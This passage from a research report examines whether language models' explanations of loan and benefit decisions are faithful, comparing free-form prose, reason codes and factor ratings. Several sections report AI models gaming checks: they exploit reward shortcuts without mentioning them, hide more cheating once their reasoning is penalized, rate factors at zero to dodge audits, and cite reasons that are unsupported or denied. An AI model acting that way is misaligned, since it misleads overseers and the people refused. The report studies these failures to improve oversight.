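Larger models consistently scored better on the researchers' measures of faithfulness. Training a model to follow instructions had no such clear effect. Models with this training gave the most faithful explanations on one set of questions, but models that only imitated human examples did so on another. Much of the difference came from the length of the explanations. Siegel and colleagues found little evidence that instruction training or different prompts could improve the trade-off between including true reasons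 and leaving out false ones. A lender that asks its model for a "very comprehensive" explanation will therefore probably get more of the true reasons but also more false ones. An overseer looking for a hidden influence might accept that, but it would be bad for an applicant trying to work out what to fix.

The finding on size is compatible with that of Lanham and colleagues, who found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning. A more capable model may have less need to write out its reasoning and still be better at naming what influenced its answer.

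#### Measuring the gain in prediction

Randomly inserted words are rarely what an overseer worries about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead used pairs of realistic cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features. The test has four steps:

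1. A model answers a question about the first case, for example whether an employee is likely to leave, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and the second case, and predicts what the first model will say about it.
3. The predictor tries again after reading the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer to the second case.

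They call their measure *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made prediction worse.

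The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5% and accuracy increases of 4 to 11 percentage points. The result held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

An older test gave a much worse result for explanations. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 predict how two small models would answer questions on 12 topics, including hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Averaged over all the topics, GPT-4 predicted no better with any type of explanation than with none. This was true of the models' own explanations and of computed ones, such as measures of how strongly each word affected the output. The models were far weaker than those of 2026. The test was also harder, because GPT-4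 had to infer how a model would behave from explanations of its answers to ten similar questions, while the later predictors saw an explanation of a nearly identical case.

#### Does the gain come from self-knowledge?

An explanation might help only because it discusses the case sensibly, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another model, from a different family, that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

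| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than those from other models, some of which were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write one, also had a small advantage. The researchers add that a model could have learned facts about its own behaviour during training, without observing its own reasoning as it decides.

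The advantage is small, however, because an explanation from a model with no information about the first model's internal workings provided about 90% of the gain. Different models may weigh the same facts similarly, so one can accurately describe another's criteria, or the predictor may benefit from any sensible discussion of the case. In either case, the 35% gain does not measure how much a model knows about itself.

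This matters more if an overseer is looking for an unusual fault than if she only wants to predict what the model will do. Another model's explanation describes what a sensible model would probably have considered, so it would leave out such a fault.

#### The explanations that mislead

Some explanations misled all five predictors, including the one that cited a principle of inaction, which the model then violated on the gender-swapped dilemma. The rate of such cases ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models whose rates the paper lists, and was around 7% for most of the strongest models.

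When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead the predictors if the second case had a different education level or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made little difference, so the misleading explanations were not mainly hiding social bias. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. Average gains were lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%, so a model that explains its medical predictions well may explain its ethical choices much less reliably.

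Inconsistent answers account for some of the errors. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, no explanation can make it fully predictable. The researchers estimated that Qwen3-32B's answers were consistent enough to allow a gain of 78%, but its explanations achieved only 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

The study is still good evidence that free-form explanations are worth reading. An overseer who reads thousands of them could learn a lot about which facts a model tends to rely on, and could test what she learned on new cases. The study is less reassuring for an applicant who has only one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading. The researchers acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no obvious incentive to mislead, and leave open how the results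 would change if a model had one.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning?

Training can create such an incentive. Developers often reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, and models sometimes find shortcuts. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that stores the tests' expected results instead of sorting anything. Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with similar shortcuts. In most cases, the models learned to exploit them almost every time but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their chains of thought.

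A developer might try to discourage shortcuts by penalizing a model whenever it writes about taking one. Google did this by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed on October 13. A penalty meant for shortcuts had also applied to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examined a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

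- Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought cheating had more than halved. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

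A lender could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose it trains its model to avoid discrimination by penalizing any reasoning that mentions an applicant's neighbourhood. The model might stop using the neighbourhood, or it might only stop writing about it. The lender would have removed the evidence it needed to tell which had happened. It would be safer not to penalize the reasoning, and to test whether the decision changes when the lender changes the applicant's address.

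### Does accountability require faithful reasons?

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that a model's explanation can be useful even if the model made it up after the decision. They apply to AI the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, which can ask questions and pass judgment. In their view, the forum judges the explanation it receives because it can't observe what happened inside the actor. They consider even a made-up reason useful because it shows which values the model appeals to, and auditors may be able to trace these back to its training data.

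Their experiment gives this view some support. They trained one version of each of three small models on everyday moral rules about fairness and cheating, and another version on rules that contradicted them. They presented the models with dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. Two of the researchers classified samples of the answers without knowing which version had produced them. The original LLaMA model appealed to safety rules in 40% of its answers and to moral principles in another 40%. After training on the contrary rules, it gave self-interested reasons, such as avoiding damage to its reputation, in 85%. An auditor who saw this change would have good grounds to inspect the training data, whether or not the reasons were faithful in each case.

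But the experiment also shows that the stated reasons can easily mislead an auditor. When the researchers instructed the models to value honesty and fairness, every LLaMA answer in the sample appealed to moral principles, even those from the version trained against these values. When they gave the original model the opposite instruction, it gave self-interested reasons in 85% of its answers, the same share as the retrained model without instructions. The auditor couldn't tell from the reasons alone whether the training or the instructions were at fault, although the two require different repairs.

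Finding the cause of an error in a single decision is even harder. Suppose a lender's model denies a nurse a loan and writes that her debts are too high for her income. The real cause is the remark "probably decline", which a clerk left in her file by mistake.

Judging the stated reason on its merits works well if her debts are in fact very low, because a reviewer can reject the reason and overturn the refusal without knowing about the remark. It can also help if her debts are moderate, provided the lender must treat its stated reason as binding. She can then point out that the lender accepted other people with the same debts.

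If the applicant's debts really are high, the stated reason looks acceptable and the refusal will probably stand, even if the model would have approved her without the remark in her file. Reviewing debts more strictly would not stop the model from refusing the next applicant because of a similar remark. To find the cause, the lender has to remove items from the file one at a time and rerun the model. With a faithful explanation, the lender would have known which item to remove first, but the unfaithful one leads it to look at the debts.

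Nguyen and colleagues also note that a clear and consistent justification for a harmful act is harder to challenge than a vague or contradictory one, whose flaws suggest that something is wrong. In a larger automated evaluation of the LLaMA version trained on contrary rules, 63% of the answers went against the accepted norm but were consistent with the model's own stated rule. A forum that judges only the quality of the reasons is therefore most likely to miss an error when the model's explanation is clear and consistent.

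US credit law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for refusing credit. A persuasive paragraph about the nurse's debts would therefore probably break the law if the lender refused her because of the clerk's remark.

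## Do a language model's reasons become more faithful when it must pick them from a list?

Researchers have not shown that picking from a list makes a model's reasons more faithful, and nobody seems to have run a fair comparison with free-form explanations. A model that can answer only with codes can't invent a new kind of reason for refusing a loan, but it can still pick a code that played no part in the refusal, and it can't name a cause that the list lacks. Studies have found that models misuse codes in ways an auditor can find and count.

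### An audit of mortgage reason codes

Agarwal and colleagues had four language models decide mortgage applications that real lenders had refused, taken from the US records for 2023. Each home was in a neighbourhood where at least half of the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers made a second version of each application using the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Only the prompt's lines for the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share changed. The applicant's income, loan, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same.

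This produced 8,373 pairs across five states. Four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, judged both versions in every pair under four prompts, making 267,936 decisions in total. One prompt had no extra instruction. The others told the model to comply with fair lending law, to ignore the make-up of the neighbourhood, or to act as a fair lending examiner. The model wrote its decision first and then, if it refused the loan, gave one or more of the nine mortgage codes.

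The researchers compared reasons only in pairs where the model had refused both versions. For each code, they counted how often the model gave it only for the minority neighbourhood and how often only for the White one. If the neighbourhood made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. The researchers ran this test separately for 15 combinations of state and minority group, and corrected for the number of tests.

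| Model, with no extra instruction | Extra refusals for minority neighbourhoods (percentage points) | Combinations with more codes for minority neighbourhoods | Combinations with more "Other" for minority neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

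An auditor checking only Mistral's decisions would have found almost nothing wrong, but its reasons varied greatly with the neighbourhood. When refusing applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 codes, against 2.56 for the matched White ones. It gave "Other" in 51.3% of these refusals, against 7.7%. This is the largest gap, but it rests on only about 78 pairs, or roughly 40 uses of "Other" against 6. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in California, where the sample was much larger, the figures were 23.1% and 2.6%.

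The models differed in the reasons they gave. Llama-3.1 gave "collateral" more often for minority neighbourhoods in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio, the application's direct measure of collateral, was identical. Qwen described as incomplete 78.1% of the Illinois applications it refused when the neighbourhood was Black, and 66.7% of the same applications when it was White. The finance model tended to give "credit history" and "insufficient cash".

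#### What the anti-bias prompts did

Testing four models on 15 combinations each gave 60 comparisons of how often they used "Other". Without an extra instruction, the models used the code significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of the 60. That rose to 35 when the prompt mentioned fair lending law and to 29 when the model played an examiner. The fair lending prompt made Qwen's reasons vaguer for minority neighbourhoods. Under it, Qwen gave "Other" in 68.1% of its refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, against 41.7% for the White versions, and gave the minority versions fewer codes overall.

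The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood, by contrast, reduced the number of gaps in "Other" to 15 and Llama-3.1's gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But Llama-3.1's explanations for the remaining refusals changed too. Its gap in "collateral", which had some basis in the prompt, disappeared, and a gap in "credit history", which had none, appeared in 10 of the 15 combinations.

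### Which of these codes were false?

The clearest failure is "credit history". The finance model gave this reason in 52.6% of its refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the White versions, although it had no credit information. The model may have picked the code because mortgage refusals often mention credit, which would be confabulation. Or it may have assumed that these applicants had bad credit and refused them for it, which would make the code a faithful report of a baseless assumption. An auditor can't tell which from the output, but can see at once that nothing in the file supports the reason.

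"Other" is harder to judge because no code on the list named the neighbourhood. Llama-3.1 refused 54.7% of the 373 applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but only 34.0% of the White versions, so at least 77 of these refusals depended on the neighbourhood. To report that truthfully, the model would have had to choose "Other", or perhaps "collateral", since a home's location affects its value. The prompt asked only for code numbers, so the model could not have added a note. The codes it cited in those cases would be a good test of its honesty, but the analysis of reasons left them out because the model had refused only one version of the application.

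This defence of "Other" is weaker for Mistral, whose decisions hardly depended on the neighbourhood. At most, the neighbourhood was a further reason for refusals that the model would have made anyway.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' codes with the ones the real lenders had reported. They used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of codes on both lists divided by the number of different codes on either list. If the lender gave only debt-to-income ratio and the model gave debt-to-income ratio, collateral and credit history, the similarity is 1/3. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. These are low partly because lenders usually give one code, and a model that gives five can then score at most 0.2. Qwen, which gave between 4.5 and 6 codes on average, had the lowest overlap.

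Low overlap with the lender's codes does not make the models unfaithful, because the lender made its own decision and could see information the models could not, including the applicant's credit score and savings. The lender's codes may also have been wrong. A model could give exactly the same reasons as the lender without having used any of them, or report its own reasons accurately and match none of the lender's.

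The audit is also a limited guide to real lending because the models had no credit scores or savings to go on, and may have relied more on the neighbourhood as a result. The researchers also used one generic chat format instead of the format each model was trained on, which may have changed how closely the models followed the anti-bias instructions.

Small models also predict credit risk poorly. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), versions of the same Mistral and Qwen models scored 0.65 and 0.59 at predicting loan repayment, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Larger models might choose codes more faithfully, though *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that size stops predicting faithfulness once a model passes a modest level of ability.

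In the audit, the code list made unsupported reasons easy to find, though it did not keep the models from giving them. A short program can flag every refusal that cites credit history when the file has none, and count the flags by state and group, without anyone sorting written explanations first.

### Rating every factor on a list

A model can also report on a list by rating every item on it, which leaves it less room to stay silent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had five recent Qwen and DeepSeek models answer questions and then rate how much each part of the question had influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. The researchers changed each part three times and recorded how often the answer changed. For a question with m parts, they calculated

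score = 1 − (1/m) × Σ (rating − share of changes that altered the answer)²

In one of their examples, the question is which of two candidates a manager is likely to hire. Changing the candidates' race and gender, their lateness, or their experience doesn't affect the answer, but removing the job's requirements or rewording the question reverses it. The true influences are therefore 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the model rates them 0.1, 0.7, 0, 0.9 and 0.3, the squared errors add up to 1.00, so the score is 1 − 1.00/5 = 0.80.

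The models averaged 0.97 on school maths problems and 0.78 on questions about several paragraphs of text. They averaged 0.71 on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias, and 0.46 on yes-or-no questions with a list of relevant facts. A model that rated everything 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, since no rating could be off by more than 0.5. The models would have scored higher on the last two sets if they had done this.

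On BBQ, the models often understated the influence of people's identity, the factor an overseer would most want to know about. On the paragraph questions, they sometimes credited paragraphs that had made no difference. Graded ratings scored better than yes-or-no ones. This is partly an effect of the measure, because a yes can't match an influence of one third, but a ticked reason code has the same drawback.

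Zhang and colleagues also warn against checking only the reasons that a model gives. Suppose an auditor can test only a few factors and picks the ones with the highest ratings. Three changes give only a rough estimate of a factor's influence, so even a truthful rating will usually lose some points when tested. A factor rated 0 is never tested, so it loses no points. The researchers calculated that the best strategy for a model maximizing only its score was to hide 37% of the factors by rating them 0. When the auditor chose factors at random, the best strategy was to rate every factor truthfully. Reserving 10% of the tests for random factors made about 98% of the ratings truthful.

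Real models nearly always chose to hide the factors when the researchers showed them the expected rewards, but did so far less often when they had to work out the incentive themselves. This is therefore mainly a danger for developers who train a model on such scores, and they can avoid most of it by testing some factors the model did not mention.

### How much can one word explain?

Early tests of self-explanations used restricted forms because researchers could check them by rerunning the model. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to list the words they needed for their answer. The researchers blanked out those words and asked again in a new conversation. If the model could still answer, the explanation was unfaithful. They also asked models to do the blanking out, or to edit the text so that the answer would change.

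No form was best in every case. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, Llama 2 did best with edits, Mistral with lists of words, and Falcon 40B with blanking. The researchers told the models not to add prose explanations because they could not check them with this test, so we don't know from this study whether prose would have been better or worse.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had two older models explain their answers by naming only the most important word in the text. They counted an explanation as faithful if blanking that word changed the answer. Only 12% to 25% of explanations passed, depending on the model and the task.

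Most of these failures were unavoidable because no single word determined the model's answer. The researchers blanked each word in turn to find the most influential one. On short messages that the smaller model had classified as positive or negative, blanking even that word changed the answer only 34% of the time, so no one-word explanation could have passed in the other 66% of cases. When the model could name as many words as it liked, its pass rate rose from 12% to 22%, although removing more words makes a change more likely. A lender that limits its model to one code creates the same problem for any refusal with several joint causes.

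Doi and colleagues raised the pass rate of the smaller model's one-word explanations to 30%, close to the maximum of 34%, by training the model on the computed words. Models trained on one style of explanation also improved on the others. This training requires computing the right answers first, and a lender that has computed the reasons for a decision could simply report them.

Ranked lists have a similar weakness to the ratings. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) reports that the factors models claimed to rely on tended to match statistical patterns in the data better than they matched the models' own behaviour. The models seem to have listed the factors a sensible decision-maker would use.

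Free-form explanations have shown similar errors. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model sorted points on a chart into groups and stated its rule in words, and the researchers drew the boundary that the rule implied. In 4 of 20 tasks, the model's predictions largely fitted the data but its stated rule did not. In another 10, neither the predictions nor the rule fitted the data, though the rule could still have correctly described the predictions. The studies of lists and of free-form explanations used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing their error rates doesn't show which form is more faithful.

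### Does the required format do harm?

Requiring a strict format can make a model's answers worse. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that strict formats cut performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%. One cause was that the format could force a model to answer before it had finished reasoning.

More recent results depend on the model. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku got 80.7% of problems right with a detailed prompt in prose, but only 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON, a machine-readable format with labelled fields. The larger Sonnet 4.6 got about 89% either way. On hard competition maths, even Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%. The format seems to lower accuracy only slightly when the problems are well within a model's ability.

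*The Format Tax* (2026) similarly reports that most models with downloadable weights lose accuracy when they must answer in a required format, while recent closed models lose almost none. Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could reason freely first and then put the result into the required format.

The mortgage audit used small models with downloadable weights and made them write the decision first, and a required format is most likely to reduce accuracy under those conditions. But a line of code numbers is much simpler than the JSON used in these studies. The studies also measured accuracy rather than faithfulness, and a model can make a worse decision and still report its reasons for it correctly.

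*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that extra structure reduced faithfulness. Models explained their answer to a text by editing the text so that the answer would change. When the prompt made them first pick out the words that looked like evidence, the edits became more plausible (smaller and more like the ones people make) but reflected the models' decisions less faithfully.

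#### Filling in the list before deciding

If a model picks its reasons from a list before deciding, those reasons might at least guide the decision. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models on tasks where a fixed rule turns the list into a decision, such as adding up the marks on a grading checklist. The researchers edited each model's list and asked the model to decide again.

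Many models made decisions that agreed with their own lists but did not follow the edited ones. On a fact-checking task, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with its original list 85% of the time, but with both the original and the edited list only 50% of the time. When a larger Qwen model traced the steps of short computer programs, the figures were 74% and 16%, apparently because it could work out the answer from the program itself and ignore the trace. Models relied on the list more when they needed it, as in grading, where the larger model's figures were 83% and 70%.

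The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake, so a loan officer who unticks a wrong reason may not get the model to reconsider. Stronger instructions helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when Somov and colleagues had a separate program calculate the decision from the list. The list then determines the outcome, although the model may still have filled it in wrongly.

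### Sorting free reasoning into codes afterwards

An overseer who wants to count a model's reasons can let it write freely and have a person or another model sort the text into codes, instead of making the model choose the codes itself. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, using reasoning about which of two groups of people to save from death. They had a language model draft a list of reasons from an earlier, unrestricted round of labelling, then revised the list until it covered most of the reasons that appeared. The final list had 17 codes, including "save more lives", "anti-discrimination" and "other". Another model read each chain of thought, marked which reasons it mentioned or acted on, and chose the main one.

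The list did not transfer well to other subjects. For BBQ and a set of everyday moral dilemmas, the researchers had to add six codes, such as honesty, duty and preventing harm. Four of the new codes accounted for 88% of the main reasons in the everyday dilemmas, so the original 17 would have missed most of them. Because the researchers still had the text, they could extend the list and sort the text again, which a lender that had collected only code numbers could not have done.

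A catch-all code was still necessary, because "other" was the main reason in 25% of BBQ cases even with the longer list. Sorting the reasons also exposed some contradictions. In 11% of the cases where a model saved the smaller group without any outside influence, it gave saving more lives as its main reason. Nearly all of these contradictions came from DeepSeek, which seems to have mixed up the two options. An auditor can search for such mismatches once the reasons have labels.

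Sorting the text does not make it more faithful. Blandfort and colleagues added short cues to the prompts, such as a user's wish to save one of the groups, and some cues pushed the model's choices significantly in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked about the cue after such a choice, in 78% of cases the model identified it but denied that it had made any difference.

Many of these denials could be true of the individual choice. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 saved the young rather than the old 58% of the time. With a cue that the user wanted to save the old, it saved the young 74% of the time. If the cue only ever pushed choices towards the young, then out of every 74 choices to save the young, it changed 16, and a denial would be correct for the other 58. The effect can't be seen in any single choice, so an overseer needs to compare many choices made with and without the cue, whether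 the model gives its reasons as codes or as prose.

### What a fair comparison would look like

Hong and Roth's study of how well explanations help to predict a model's next answer comes closest to a direct comparison. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised the share of exact predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points. Templates that named only the most important word made almost no difference, while those that quoted a whole sentence helped much more. This suggests that a label can be too short to be useful even when it reports a computed reason. But the templates reported computed reasons while the models wrote the prose themselves, so the explanations differed in source as well as form.

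A cleaner experiment would have the same model explain the same decisions in both forms:

1. The model decides each case before it learns how it will have to explain itself, so the format can't affect the decision.
2. The researchers copy the conversation at that point. In one copy they ask for up to three codes, and in the other for up to three reasons in ordinary words. The limits must match, because longer explanations mention more of everything.
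3. They change each item in the application several times and record how often the decision changes. They also change some items in pairs, to catch joint effects.
4. Someone who has not seen those results matches each code and each statement to an item in the application, or notes that it matches none.
5. The researchers score both forms against the same measurements.
6. They repeat the test with an influential item missing from the code list.

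They would also have to rerun the unchanged applications, because some decisions would change by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs.

Suppose a model refuses an applicant, and tests show that the applicant's neighbourhood mattered most, but the code list has no entry for neighbourhood. The file contains no credit history, so credit history can't have influenced the decision.

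| Possible reason | Share of changes that reverse the refusal | Among the codes? | In the prose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbourhood | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 0.1 | No | No |
| Credit history | 0 | Yes | No |

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives the codes 0.55 and the prose 0.95. If the list had included the neighbourhood and the model had ticked it as well, the codes would have scored 0.70. If the model had instead left out the credit history, they would have scored 0.80. The experiment can therefore measure the accuracy lost when the list lacks a reason separately from the accuracy lost when the model invents one. In another case, the model might invent a credit history in its prose instead.

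If codes did worse than free-form explanations only when the list lacked the right reason, lenders could add the missing reasons. If the model invented reasons equally often in both forms, the choice between them would depend on which form makes invented reasons easier to catch. The test would not be expensive. Changing each of eight items ten times in 500 applications would require 40,000 extra decisions per model, fewer than the 66,984 that each model made in the mortgage audit.

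## Does a true reason help the person who reads it?

A lender or benefit agency can give a true reason that barely helps the reader. An applicant may fix every problem listed in the notice, apply again and get another refusal. A reviewer may read a convincing explanation and accept a decision she would otherwise have questioned.

### One true reason, two refusals

In Arunkumar's public-housing case, the family's assets and its home each made it ineligible, but the language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced its assets, it would have been refused again. The explanation would still pass the usual tests of faithfulness because it names a rule that did bar the family.

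It lacks *recourse validity*. An explanation has this property if the person could get a different decision by changing some or all of the facts it gives as reasons, without changing what they asked for. A student who wants a Pell grant, a US grant for students with low incomes, has no recourse if they can only get approved by applying for a different kind of aid.

Arunkumar works out from the rules alone when an explanation will fail. Call a set of facts an independent reason if it is enough for a refusal by itself and contains nothing unnecessary. The family has two, {assets} and {home}. Let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request itself. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

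Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every independent reason R

The cited facts, Δ, must include at least one fact from each reason. If Δ misses a reason completely, that reason's facts stay as they are and still justify a refusal. If Δ includes a fact from every reason, the remaining facts don't contain a complete reason, so some change to the cited facts will lead to approval. Mathematicians call such a Δ a hitting set. Here the reasons are {assets} and {home}, which share no facts, so the family needs to hear about both.

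A single reason is therefore enough only if it and every other reason share a fact that the person can change. Suppose the agency barred families who own a home and rent it out, and also families who own a home near their work. If a family broke both rules, the agency could cite either one, because selling the home would solve both problems.

### How often do models leave out a reason that matters?

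Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four decide whether to allow requests to computer systems. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent reasons, fixing the problem named in any one of them would not have reversed the refusal 95% to 100% of the time. The exception was a set of rules for a code-sharing site, where the reasons all involved the user's role. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how many real applicants have several problems at once.

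Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. In the main test, the programs had already made the decisions, and the models received the facts, the rules and the outcome. The models therefore only had to read the rules correctly and didn't need any insight into their own workings.

Arunkumar first tested whether a check for correctness would find the unhelpful explanations, using the *AUROC*. This measure pairs explanations that offer recourse with ones that do not, and gives the share of pairs in which the check scores the helpful one higher, counting ties as half. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing at random scores 0.5. Checking whether the explanation named a reason from the program's own record scored 0.49 on refusals with several reasons. On refusals with only one reason, the same check scored 0.93 for small models, because the person then needed only the true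 reason.

Among explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% still left the person with no way to get a different decision. The rate of recourse-valid explanations was 23% to 70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, 44% to 97% for those with 27 to 32 billion, and 92% to 99% for five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rates for four of the open models rose from 40–77% to 89–99% when the models could reason before answering.

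The table shows the average share of explanations that offered recourse, by the number of independent reasons.

| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models asked for every reason | Open models that reason first | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row rests on only 34 cases, but every group did worse as the reasons multiplied.

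Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every reason raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 models that had started below 90%, and by at most 5 points for the commercial ones. It also increased the average number of facts cited in the small models' explanations from 3.3 to 4.6, but for 10 of the 11 small models, a smaller share of those facts belonged to any reason for the refusal. Siegel and colleagues found the same trade-off when models explained their own answers.

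Three small models were told to say exactly what the person should change, but their explanations offered recourse about as often as before. Over 80% of the explanations proposed a specific change, but when Arunkumar made exactly those changes and reran the program, it approved the request only 17% to 21% of the time. Recourse validity can therefore overstate how useful an explanation is, because an explanation can cite the right facts and still recommend the wrong change.

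Some people also have no recourse. For example, lifetime registration as a sex offender bars someone from public housing regardless of how their assets change. When Arunkumar treated such facts as fixed, no possible change would have helped in 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons, again counting all combinations equally. A useful explanation would include this information, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

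#### Asking a better question

An overseer who can't run the program may ask another language model to check the explanations. Three models rated each explanation from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5, and the ratings barely separated the helpful explanations from the rest (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna had an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B had 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B had only 0.67. An overseer would therefore have to test a model on cases with known answers before relying on its ratings.

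A human reviewer could ask the same question. She can confirm from the bank statements that this family's assets are above the limit. But to decide whether we would admit the family if its assets were lower, she would have to go back through the rest of the file, where she would find the home.

### Four codes can fail in the same way

The hitting-set result applies to fixed reason codes as well as to prose explanations. Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone who fails any of eight rules, and an applicant fails five. Her notice lists four. She spends a year dealing with those four, applies again, and is refused for the fifth, which the first notice left out.

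The lender should have listed all five reasons. Each code it gave was true, and it could cite the CFPB's advice about four reasons, but the duty to disclose every principal reason takes priority over that advice. In Arunkumar's cases with four or more independent reasons, the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal involved 4.5 facts on average, so a notice with four codes would often have been too short.

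In practice, a notice with one code may be the bigger problem, since most of the mortgage refusals that Horowitz and colleagues studied had only one. Many of those applicants probably had only one reason against them. But if a lender's software checks its rules in order and stops at the first failure, it will record only one reason even when there are several. The lender could at least state on the notice that it had not checked the remaining rules.

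Scorecards raise a different problem, because several moderate shortfalls can add up to a refusal. The woman with 145 points, for example, needed to improve on more than her two weakest items, and her notice would have to include that fact.

Reason codes seem to work well enough when there is only one problem. Arunkumar cites user studies by Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) in which people who were refused for a single reason got a better outcome as often with reason codes as with explanations of what would have changed the decision.

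### What a list of principal reasons takes for granted

Even a complete list of reasons may be hard to act on. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares the reasons in US credit notices with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. It identifies four assumptions that must hold for either kind of explanation to be useful.

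The first is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and ten points for every year in the same job, and requires 60 points. A man who earns $45,000 and has been in his job for a year scores 55. On paper, he needs either another $5,000 of income or another six months in his job.

| What he does | Income points | Job points | Total |
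|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Takes a new job that pays $5,000 more | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Stays six months at the same pay | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Stays three months and gets a $2,500 raise | 47.5 | 12.5 | 60 |

If the notice lists "income" and the applicant changes jobs to earn more, he ends up further from approval. If he stays where he is, he needs a smaller raise than he would expect from the explanation, because he also gains points over time.

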